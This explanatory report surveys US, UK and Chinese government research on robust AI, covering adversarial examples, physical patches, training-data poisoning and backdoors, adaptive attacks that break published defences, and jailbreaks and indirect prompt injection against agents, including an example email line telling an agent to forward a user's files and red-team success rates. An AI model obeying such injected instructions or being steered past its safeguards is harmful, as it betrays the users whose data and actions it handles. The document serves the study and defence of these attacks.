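# Government research programmes on robust AI in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

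## What can go wrong with an AI model, and which agencies work on it

The robustness of an AI system is how well it maintains its performance when its inputs, surroundings or training data change, whether by accident or by attack. Adversarial robustness refers only to how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Definitions of both terms vary between official documents. Since 2017, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and China have funded research on robustness and issued orders and rules about it, partly because armed forces want to use AI in unfamiliar conditions and against active opponents.

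Much of the research began with image classifiers, where the failures are still easiest to see. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its average error on many labelled examples is small, rather than writing its rules by hand. The result is a statistical fit to those examples, and the procedure does not guarantee that the classifier will behave well on inputs unlike them.

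### Five ways to misread a stop sign

In February 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced GARD, a programme on defending AI against deception. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) illustrates the need for it with a stop sign whose visual alterations would not confuse a human driver, but led a machine-learning system in a self-driving car to label it a 45 mph speed limit. A car relying on that label would accelerate into the junction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and fooled a road-sign classifier rather than a car in traffic.

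The classifier can also misread the same sign without any attacker, for example if it was trained on photographs taken in summer and the car now drives through snow with a different camera. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Given a digital photograph of the stop sign, an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, then make changes too small to see. On a real road, the attacker cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to put something in the scene. The stickers are an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern that misleads a vision system. A patch can be visible, since a passer-by may take it for graffiti, but it has to keep working as distance, angle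 and lighting change.

Poisoning happens earlier, when someone slips altered or mislabelled pictures into the training data. If the tampering makes the model worse on most inputs, developers usually notice because ordinary accuracy scores drop. Tampering that changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs is much harder to find.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choosing. The model learned to connect the patch with that class. A road-sign model with a backdoor might label ordinary stop signs correctly but label them as speed limits when they carry a yellow square. Testing the model on photographs without the trigger will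 not reveal the backdoor, and anyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor too.

Attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

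### Training against the worst case

To defend a model, researchers first have to state what the attacker may do. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, write the altered image as *x′* = *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original and *δ* is the perturbation, the change made to each pixel. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives *x′* a different label from *x*.

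The size of the perturbation *δ* can be measured in several ways. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation is bounded if its size does not exceed a fixed limit, usually written *ε*. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and an L∞ limit of 8, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8. The limit is a stand-in for whether a person would notice the change, which nobody knows how to measure properly.

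Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that goal with one that has since become standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* and *y* for an image and its correct label drawn from the data *D*, *S* for the set of allowed perturbations and *L* for the loss. The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on a given image. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the average of these losses over the data.

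The computer alternates between attacking the model and updating it. It changes the image in a small step that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the bound if the step went too far, and repeats this several times. Then it updates the model's parameters on the altered image, using the correct label. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used this method, called adversarial training, to reach an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

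If the loss is small for every perturbation in *S*, no allowed attack can fool the model. But the model was trained only on changes inside *S*, and the objective doesn't penalise mistakes outside it. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than an L∞ limit of 8 allows, and snow also exceeds that limit, so a model can do perfectly on this objective and still fail on both.

There is a second gap even within the bound, because nobody computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The attack finds a bad perturbation, but it may not be the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which is good evidence, though not proof, that nothing much worse lay within reach of that kind of search. Other methods do yield proofs, again for a stated kind of change, but Vassilev and colleagues note that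 the most rigorous of them, formal verification, is still hard to scale to large models. Adversarial training also adds computing time and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find an attack that works on it, and use the same attack on the real target, where it often succeeds.

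An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defence scrambles the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to nudge each pixel. Standard attacks then fail and the defence scores well, but the damaging inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can replace that step with a smooth approximation and find them again. Researchers broke a series of published defences this way, and Vassilev and colleagues report that one team got past 13 of them with attacks designed for each. A test that replays old attacks measures whether the designers have dealt with attacks they could prepare for, so a buyer learns little from it about a later attacker who has studied the product.

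### Language models and agents

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will process on someone else's behalf. Indirect injection became more serious once developers built agents, software that calls a model repeatedly and lets its output trigger actions such as sending mail or running code. A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains a line telling the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first published in January 2025, traces the weakness to a design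 in which the developer's instructions and the outside data reach the model as one input, with no firm boundary between them.

Only part of the mathematics carries over. An attacker who can write any message is not limited by *ε*, so there is no compact set *S* to train against. Many defenders relied instead on lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

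CAISI had found the same jump in its own experiment. Its staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then ranked among the best models at resisting such attacks. They used a public test suite that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a chat workspace. The strongest attack already in the suite worked 11% of the time. A red team, a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses, then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and keeping the rest for testing. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on those remaining tasks. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%.

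Newer models resist attacks better, but not reliably. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper behind the contest, notes as a caveat that most of the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off.

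Whether an attack succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. According to Anthropic figures released in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, one injection attack failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with safeguards on, the attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Progress has come in making models harder to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that, over several model generations,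 the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system they tried, a finding that The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* repeated in May 2026. Several hours may be enough to discourage a casual amateur, but it gives little protection to a defence ministry, whose likely opponent is another state with time and staff. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what a model exposed to untrusted data can reach.

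### The American agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense's agency for high-risk research. Founded in 1958, it runs no laboratories of its own and pays universities and companies to do the work. A programme begins with a programme manager, a specialist hired for a few years, who sets a technical goal and presents it to possible bidders at a Proposers Day. Hava Siegelmann filled this role for GARD. DARPA also publishes a broad agency announcement, which sets out the goals, tests and targets and invites proposals.

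DARPA then funds several teams, often with rival approaches, and usually divides the work into phases with measurements along the way. It can drop a team that falls short. The programme is designed to end after some years, whatever it has found. Its lasting effect depends on transition, which means handing a result to an organisation that will use it. DARPA cannot make a military service want the result or pay for it.

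IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies. At a conference in September 2019, its former director Jason Matheny estimated that less than one percent of research and development funding for AI was going to AI security, and said that developers had built many current techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind". C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reports the estimate but gives no calculation behind it, so it is best taken as a well-placed insider's estimate for that year.

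The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and standards. Its guidance on attacks against AI is voluntary. CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests commercial models, and the Department of Commerce has also told it to develop evaluation methods with defence and intelligence agencies. The centre's name has changed with the politics. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and published its work on agents as CAISI, but NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

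The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs the armed forces. It buys AI systems, tests them and sets the rules for their military use.

Some of these bodies' work starts with an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. An order can require agencies to write guidance, report on the AI they use, or put conditions into the contracts they sign. It cannot appropriate money or override a statute, and it applies to private companies only where an existing law gives the government power over them. Courts can strike an order down, and the next president can revoke it.

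Two recent renamings show the limits of presidential orders. The September 2025 order that introduced "Department of War" made it a secondary title, because changing the department's legal name takes an act of Congress. A year later, another order changed the government's term for AI to "Super Intelligence" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). In November 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security corrected a journalist who had said "AI", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* Unlike the secretary, the journalist does not work for the president and can go on saying "AI".

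### The British and Chinese bodies

In the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces and sets the rules for their use of AI. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) contracts research to universities and companies, but also employs its own scientists, who do much of the work that DARPA pays others to do. AISI is part of the civilian science department.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology draws up national research plans and directs large programmes towards goals the state has chosen. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which comes under the ministry, supports basic research, mainly through competitive grants to scientists at universities and institutes.

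## How official documents define robustness

Several of these bodies have published documents that call for robust AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The wording determines which failures a research team or supplier has to test for. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act, offers a useful way to compare definitions. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without settling what that means or how to assess it. The study separates "robustness of what" (which aspects of performance should stay stable) from "robustness to what" (which disturbances the system has to withstand).

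### DARPA's two definitions

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the broad agency announcement for the programme, covers only attacks that "induce incorrect behavior" in machine learning systems "by manipulating their inputs". These inputs include digital images, street signs with stickers on them and training data. The attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing.

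DARPA told bidders to leave out data theft and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data by studying the model. It also excluded ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting the server that runs the model, and any work on military systems or datasets.

DARPA's announcement also excludes general noise. Engineers who design for noise treat disturbances as random, so they can reasonably ignore a harmful pattern that would appear once in a billion images. An attacker who finds that pattern can produce it every time, so a model that copes well with noise may still fail on every attacked image. This is a good reason not to accept noise tests as evidence of security, but a weaker reason to exclude noise altogether. Elsewhere in the announcement, DARPA says it hopes systems will also withstand the disturbances of real-world operation, but it sets no target for this.

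The narrow scope makes robustness measurable, because an evaluator can compare a model's accuracy with and without an attack. DARPA set numerical targets on that basis, the last of which was for defences to recover more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. It also planned to consider computing costs, since a defence might reach the target but be too expensive to run.

Seven years later, DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report that sets research problems for university teams, defines adversarial robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its integrity and intended performance" when "a thinking adversary" attacks it. The definition still excludes accidents, but it now covers "the entire model-to-mission pipeline" rather than just a model. An attacker might corrupt the training data, misuse the tools that an agent can call, or take over one agent to deceive the others. The attacker may also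 be another AI system that probes for weaknesses thousands of times a second.

In computer security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has altered a system or its data without permission. Accuracy does not capture this, because a model with a backdoor has lost its integrity even if its measured performance is unchanged. DARPA does not define the term in the report, and there is no accepted measure of it. One of the research problems is to develop uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack that officials can rely on when they certify systems.

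### Presidential orders and NIST's framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* in 2019, the day before DARPA posted the GARD announcement. The order gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards in support of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". Another clause calls for standards that minimise vulnerability to malicious attack. The order does not define "robust", so the word could cover attacks, bad weather or both. It defines only "open data" and "artificial intelligence", the latter as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". Nobody can test a system against the order's wording, although presidents normally leave technical terms to a standards agency.

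The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) sets out principles for civilian agencies that use AI. Two of them largely cover robustness, though the word "robust" is not among the principles. The "accurate, reliable, and effective" principle requires agencies to keep their use of AI consistent with the use cases for which its developers trained it. This loosely addresses distribution shift, because it bars agencies from moving a model to a new setting but does not require the model to keep working if its existing setting changes. The "safe, secure, and resilient" principle requires agencies to ensure resilience against "systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation".

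The order sets no thresholds. The president's budget office writes the common guidance, and each agency appoints officials to carry out the principles. The order exempts the Department of Defense, as well as defence and national security systems in other agencies, but refers them to their own departments' principles.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, separates validity and reliability from security and resilience. It places robustness under validity and reliability and defines it as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. It covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under security. NIST sets no pass mark and leaves each organisation to choose how much risk it will tolerate. A team could therefore do substantial work on robustness in NIST's sense without running any attacks, whereas a GARD team could work on robustness in DARPA's sense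 without testing how a model handles ordinary changes in conditions, such as rain.

### What "robust" means to the UK Ministry of Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) contains five ethical principles for military AI. The fifth, reliability, is that "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The ministry explains that a reliable system must meet its design criteria and perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", which staff must review as the system learns or moves to new settings. It also briefly explains "secure", but it does not explain "robust". That word appears again only in a call for "a robust approach to cybersecurity, data protection and privacy", where it means little more than "thorough".

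*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive usually called JSP 936, defines robustness as an AI's ability to "handle inputs outside of its intended design and respond appropriately". The limits of the intended design are set by the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the developers built the system to work. Robustness concerns how the AI behaves outside that domain, while reliability concerns how well it performs within it.

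A system can "respond appropriately" without doing its job. If mud covers the camera of a self-driving supply truck, the truck may pull over and call for help. Under JSP 936 it has arguably behaved robustly, but under any definition based on maintained performance it has failed completely. Pulling over may be appropriate on a training ground but disastrous under fire. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes failing safely from continuing to operate after a failure, and tells project teams to consider which they need.

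JSP 936 covers deliberate attack mainly under "secure", along with accidental loss of data and the effects of connecting AI to other systems. The ministry adds resilience, the ability to manage and recover from failure, which the 2022 principle had not mentioned. These terms overlap. In its passage on assurance, the ministry notes that an opponent's actions may push a system outside its design domain, in which case the same event concerns both robustness and security.

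Guidance for project teams blurs the terms further. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a discussion card produced with Dstl, lists adversarial attacks under robustness and again under security. It describes a robust system as one that handles the unexpected "without failing catastrophically", which is a lower bar than responding appropriately. A companion card, *Measuring Robustness*, has four things for developers to demonstrate:

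- They have anticipated unusual inputs and tested the system under noise and degraded data.
- The system has a fallback, such as a safe mode or a call to a human operator.
- It withstands attacks such as spoofing and data manipulation.
- Its adaptive responses stay within predictable bounds.

Despite its title, the card contains no unit of measurement or threshold. It applies the ministry's 2022 wording about "acceptable performance parameters" to robustness, although the ministry wrote it to explain reliability. The cards are non-binding training aids, but they show how easily the terms are confused in practice.

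JSP 936, a UK Ministry of Defence directive, deliberately sets no threshold or scale for dependability. It requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it. Each project must define its own performance targets, and the risk owner, the person accountable for a given risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. There is a reasonable case for this, since a program that sorts job applications and one that helps to aim a weapon should not have to meet the same threshold. However, nobody can use the directive to compare two systems, and how well it works depends a good deal on how willing risk owners are to reject weak evidence.

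### Four parts of resilience in a Chinese study

*Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject more finely than any of the American or British documents. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation supported the study, which was submitted to a Chinese engineering journal in August 2025. It is a proposal by researchers that no agency or company has to follow.

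In this scheme, resilience has four parts. Robustness is the ability to keep giving stable and accurate output despite disturbances such as changes in lighting, sensor errors and distribution shift. Defensibility is the ability to recognise and resist attacks, including adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, as well as tampering and abuse of access from inside. Recoverability is the ability to return quickly to normal after a failure, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the model. Evolvability is the ability to adapt and improve as tasks, surroundings and threats change.

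The study explains robustness with a diagram in which a large region represents everything the model can do, and a smaller region inside it represents the conditions in which the model works dependably. Between the two, the model still produces answers, but no one can be sure they are reliable. Li and colleagues place hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, in this gap. Enlarging the inner region also makes attacks take more effort, so robustness gives some passive protection against them. Defending against attacks, however, does little to prevent errors that arise without an attacker.

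This is an argument for funding robustness and defensibility separately, but the researchers' own reviews of the two overlap. They include adversarial training and defences against backdoors among methods for improving robustness, then include adversarial training again under defensibility. The overlap is hard to avoid because the same training procedure can help with both problems.

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, has an entry on robustness that covers both changing operating conditions and malicious interference. Adversarial attacks and poisoned training data also have their own entries, so an attack can fall under two entries, as it can on the British card.

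The meaning of "resilience" also varies between these documents. In Executive Order 13960 it means withstanding malicious exploitation, in JSP 936 it means managing and recovering from failure, and Li and colleagues use it as the name of the whole subject.

### The definitions side by side

| Document | Accident or attack | Model or whole system | A number or a judgement | Who decides what is enough |
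|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, GARD announcement | Attack only | Mainly the model and its inputs | Numerical targets, weighed against cost | DARPA, with tests by a government evaluator |
| DARPA, AI Forge report | Attack only | Everything from training data to mission | Measures still to come | Officials who certify systems |
| Trump administration, Order 13859 | Unclear for "robust"; attack in a separate clause | Systems that use AI | Neither | Left to later standards |
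| Trump administration, Order 13960 | Attack under resilience; unsuitable use under reliability | An agency's application of AI | Judgement | Civilian agencies, under budget office guidance |
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Both, under separate headings | Whole system | Judgement | The organisation using the framework |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 principle | Both, without a clear division | Whole system | Judgement about "acceptable" performance | Nobody named in the principle |
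| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Both, mostly under separate headings | The AI within its wider system | Judgement, with targets for each project | Risk owners |
| Li and colleagues | Accident under robustness; attack under defensibility | Whole system | No agreed measure yet | Nobody named; the study calls for common standards |

### A drone that misses lorries

Suppose a military drone carries a camera and a detector, which is a model that draws a box around each vehicle in view. Its developers trained it on footage from clear days, and engineers periodically retrain it on images from recent flights. One foggy morning, the detector misses half the lorries on a road. A week later, an opponent ties a printed sheet over the roof of a lorry, and the detector misses that lorry in bright sunshine. Then someone slips pictures of white-striped lorries labelled "bare ground" into the retraining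 set, and the next version of the detector ignores any lorry with a white stripe.

Fog falls outside both DARPA definitions of robustness because it is not an attack. The AI Forge report places changes in operating conditions under AI control, a separate research area concerned with whether a system reliably carries out what people intend. Fog does count as a robustness problem under the definitions used by Li and colleagues and by NIST. Under JSP 936, the answer depends on the design domain the developers set. If the domain includes fog, a detector that fails in fog is unreliable. If it does not, the detector must respond appropriately, perhaps by warning the operator that its results are no longer usable. Suppliers therefore have some incentive to define the domain narrowly, since a warning is easier to deliver than a detector that works in fog. The ministry limits this incentive by requiring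 a clear statement of the operating context, which at least lets buyers see that fog is not included.

GARD was meant to address attacks like the printed sheet. DARPA banned the use of military systems and datasets, so a GARD team would have studied the attack on something other than this drone. The AI Forge definition also covers the attack, and Li and colleagues would call it a failure of defensibility. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 places it under security and requires analysis of misleading inputs that cause an AI to give a wrong output.

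All of these documents cover the poisoned retraining set, but with gaps. The DARPA announcement let GARD teams choose between defending against poisoning and defending against attacks on a finished model, so a team could meet its targets without working on poisoned data. How the intruder got into the image store would be out of scope, as ordinary cybersecurity. In Li and colleagues' scheme, this one incident involves several parts of resilience. Defensibility fails when the bad pictures get in, recoverability matters when engineers restore the old model, and the retraining itself is an example of evolvability.

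JSP 936 requires staff to test an updated model for both old and new behaviour, but ordinary test images would not reveal the stripe. A separate rule matters more here, which is that staff must assure and document the origin of all training and test data. This is feasible for a few thousand pictures from the ministry's own drones, but much harder if the supplier built the detector on top of a large public model. In the AI Forge report, DARPA calls it "likely intractable" to guarantee the integrity of data collected at internet scale, and would rather limit the harm that bad data can do.

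Executive Order 13960 would not apply to any of the three failures, because the drone belongs to the military. A civilian agency that flew the same aircraft to count vehicles near a wildfire would have to ask whether developers trained the detector for use in fog, and ensure resilience against the sheet and the poisoned pictures.

Most of these definitions sort failures by cause, but the drone's operator knows only that a lorry went undetected, and the cause may take weeks to establish. Mud on a lorry's roof could confuse the detector just as the printed sheet does, but it would count as an accident. DARPA acknowledges a version of this difficulty, since one of the AI Forge problems is to tell harmless distribution shift from data that an attacker has injected. The definition in JSP 936 partly avoids it, because an operator can check whether conditions are outside the design domain without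 knowing who or what changed them. That check works for fog but helps less against the printed sheet, since the weather is clear, the lorry is ordinary and the drone appears to be operating as its designers intended.

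## DARPA's GARD programme: general defences against deception

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) was DARPA's attempt to protect models against attacks like the printed sheet on the lorry. A defender who has seen the sheet can photograph it and train the detector to ignore it, but the opponent can then print a different one. DARPA planned four years of research to find defences that would still work against the new sheet.

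By early 2019 researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences. DARPA described an arms race in which each new defence worked only until someone found a way round it, while attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model. Some theorists had begun to suspect that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, would always be vulnerable to such attacks. DARPA considered adversarial training promising, but it was slow and did not stop attacks outside the limits chosen for training.

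Hava Siegelmann, who started the programme, said in DARPA's launch statement, "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms." Bruce Draper, who took over shortly before the research began, told Federal News Network about halfway through the programme that there were few known real-world attacks and that most amounted to mischief. DARPA was funding protection against a threat it expected to grow as AI spread into cars, railways and weapons.

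DARPA wanted the programme to produce a theory of why models can be deceived, general defences based on that theory, and a way to test defences in realistic scenarios to find out which works best with the resources available. It turned away proposals aimed at a single attack. It also turned away methods that only detect attacks, because a self-driving car that detects tampering with a sign still has to determine what the sign means.

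Siegelmann's favourite model for a general defence was the immune system, which fights off an infection and responds better the next time. DARPA invited bidders to borrow from biology, but warned them that it would score defences only on how well they worked.

### A separate team for the tests

DARPA divided the contracts between teams working on theory or defences and a single team that would build the testbed, which was software for attacking each defence and measuring the result. An organisation with a theory or defence contract could not have any part of the testbed contract, so that no team would evaluate its own work. DARPA separately appointed a government evaluator, who designed the scenarios and ran the tests.

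Every defence team had to work on still images and also on sound, video or both. Much of the earlier research had used small, simple pictures, so DARPA required datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It also required each phase to include at least one test in the physical world. A defence that checks digital files for tampering, for example, would not detect a sticker on a sign.

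The first phase lasted 12 months and used one sensor at a time. The second and third lasted 18 months each. In the second phase, teams would combine several sensors of the same type, such as two cameras, and face backdoors as well as mixtures of known attacks. (IARPA's related TrojAI programme worked on finding backdoors in finished models.) In the third, they would combine different types, such as a camera and a microphone, and could let the defended system gather more evidence. For example, a drone that could not clearly identify a lorry might fly round to see it from the other side.

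DARPA also planned to give the attacker more information as the programme went on, with black-box attacks in the second phase and white-box attacks in the third. A defence could therefore pass an early test against an attacker who knew very little about it.

DARPA barred teams from inventing new attacks. They could use only published ones, including any that appeared during the programme. This made it hard to include adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, because nobody has yet published an attack on a defence that is still new. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to each scenario, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. The difficulty of the tests depended heavily on how much the testers adapted the attacks, and on whether they also tailored them to the defence being tested.

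### DARPA's two scores

DARPA scored defences with four measurements of accuracy. *N* is the accuracy of an ordinary model when nobody attacks it, and *P* is the accuracy of the same model under attack. *B* is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, the baseline, for which DARPA suggested adversarial training. *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. The two scores are:

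$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM, the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. A useless defence scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. DIBD, the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy the baseline recovers, so a score above 1 means the new defence is better.

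Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly in normal use but only 10% under attack. The baseline raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 60%. The new defence recovers 50 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 50/30, or about 1.67.

DARPA raised its goals with each phase:

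| Phase | Months | Images: DFOM and DIBD above | Sound and video: DFOM and DIBD above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| 2 | 13–30 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 |
| 3 | 31–48 | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 |

The defence in the example meets both Phase 1 goals for images but neither Phase 2 goal. To meet the Phase 2 goals, its accuracy under attack would have to exceed 66% for DFOM and 70% for DIBD.

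No defence could meet the final DIBD goal in this example, because the baseline is too good. A perfect defence would restore accuracy to 90%, recovering all 80 points, but 80/30 is only 2.67 and the goal is above 3. It would therefore fail if teams had to meet both goals, but DARPA's announcement does not make clear whether they did or could pass by meeting just one.

The same thing happens in general. Write *r* for the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers, which is (*B* − *P*)/(*N* − *P*). Dividing one score by the other gives:

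$$\text{DIBD}=\frac{\text{DFOM}}{r}$$

If the defended model under attack is no more accurate than the ordinary model when not under attack, then *M* cannot exceed *N*, DFOM cannot exceed 1 and DIBD cannot exceed 1/*r*. A DIBD of 3 therefore requires a baseline that recovers at most a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD of 100, the final figure for sound and video, requires one that recovers at most 1%. In the example above, the 1% limit means the baseline could score no more than 10.8% under attack, compared with 10% for a model with no defence.

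*M* could in principle exceed *N*, because *N* is the accuracy of the undefended model and the defended model might be more accurate overall. It would be strange to set a target that relied on this.

The most likely explanation for the figure of 100 is that DARPA thought existing defences for sound and video were almost worthless. It noted in 2019 that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio model, or a defence against one. If so, the target is less ambitious than it looks, because almost any real defence would beat such a weak baseline many times over. A weak baseline also makes the score unstable. If the baseline were improved to recover 5% of the loss, the highest possible DIBD would fall from 100 to 20, even though the new defence had not changed. If the baseline recovers nothing, the formula divides by zero.

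DFOM is the more informative score for a buyer, but neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. A defence could achieve 66% accuracy under attack, for a DFOM of 0.7, but reduce everyday accuracy from 90% to 70%. A hospital that expects few attacks might reasonably refuse it. Draper acknowledged this trade-off in a 2023 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, and said that policymakers need to know how much accuracy they lose and how much robustness they gain.

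DARPA knew that two numbers would not be enough, so it also planned to record how many queries or poisoned samples an attacker needed, how much computing time and energy the defence used, and what types of error the defence made. It warned that testers could make a defence look good on a simpler measure, *N* − *M*, by pairing it with a weak attack. DFOM has the same problem, because *M* is high whenever the attack fails for any reason.

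Scores vary with the images that testers happen to choose, so DARPA also required the target values to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results from random samples. The wording could mean that nine samples in ten must reach the target, or that only the best tenth must, which is a far easier test. The stricter reading fits DARPA's stated purpose better.

### What the teams built

Thirteen organisations were working on GARD at the halfway point, and Draper later counted 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on defences, and companies most of the work on testing.

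The chipmaker Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology formed one defence team. Intel said in 2020 that the team would improve object detection by checking for coherence in space, time and meaning. A real bus takes up one continuous region of a picture, does not vanish between two frames of a video, and is rarely found in a kitchen. A patch that makes a detector report a bus on the kitchen wall might pass one of these checks, but is less likely to pass all three. The approach fits GARD's aims because it does not depend on knowing what the patch looks like. However, it could wrongly flag a real but unusual scene, such as a bus that has crashed into a building.

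GARD's best-known products are its tools for testing defences, which DARPA released to the public. In DARPA (2021), Draper compared the release to cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that outsiders can try to break them. Draper also gave a military reason for helping civilians, telling the Open Source Initiative that an adversary could paralyse a city by making its private self-driving cars crash, without attacking a military system.

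The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences that programmers can add to their own software. IBM had already built it, and Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). GARD's teams added datasets and methods of evaluation. ART also covers attacks outside GARD's scope, such as copying a model by studying its answers. IBM Research explains that a library of defences also needs attacks, because developers have to create adversarial examples to test whether a defence works.

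The company Two Six Technologies built the testbed, Armory. The user writes a configuration file that names a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence, and Armory runs the whole test in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same way on different computers. According to Two Six Labs' *armory-testbed*, each attack and defence follows a standard format from ART, so a tester can replace one without rewriting the rest. Draper intended ART for developers and Armory for the people who check systems, including purchased ones, before an organisation uses them.

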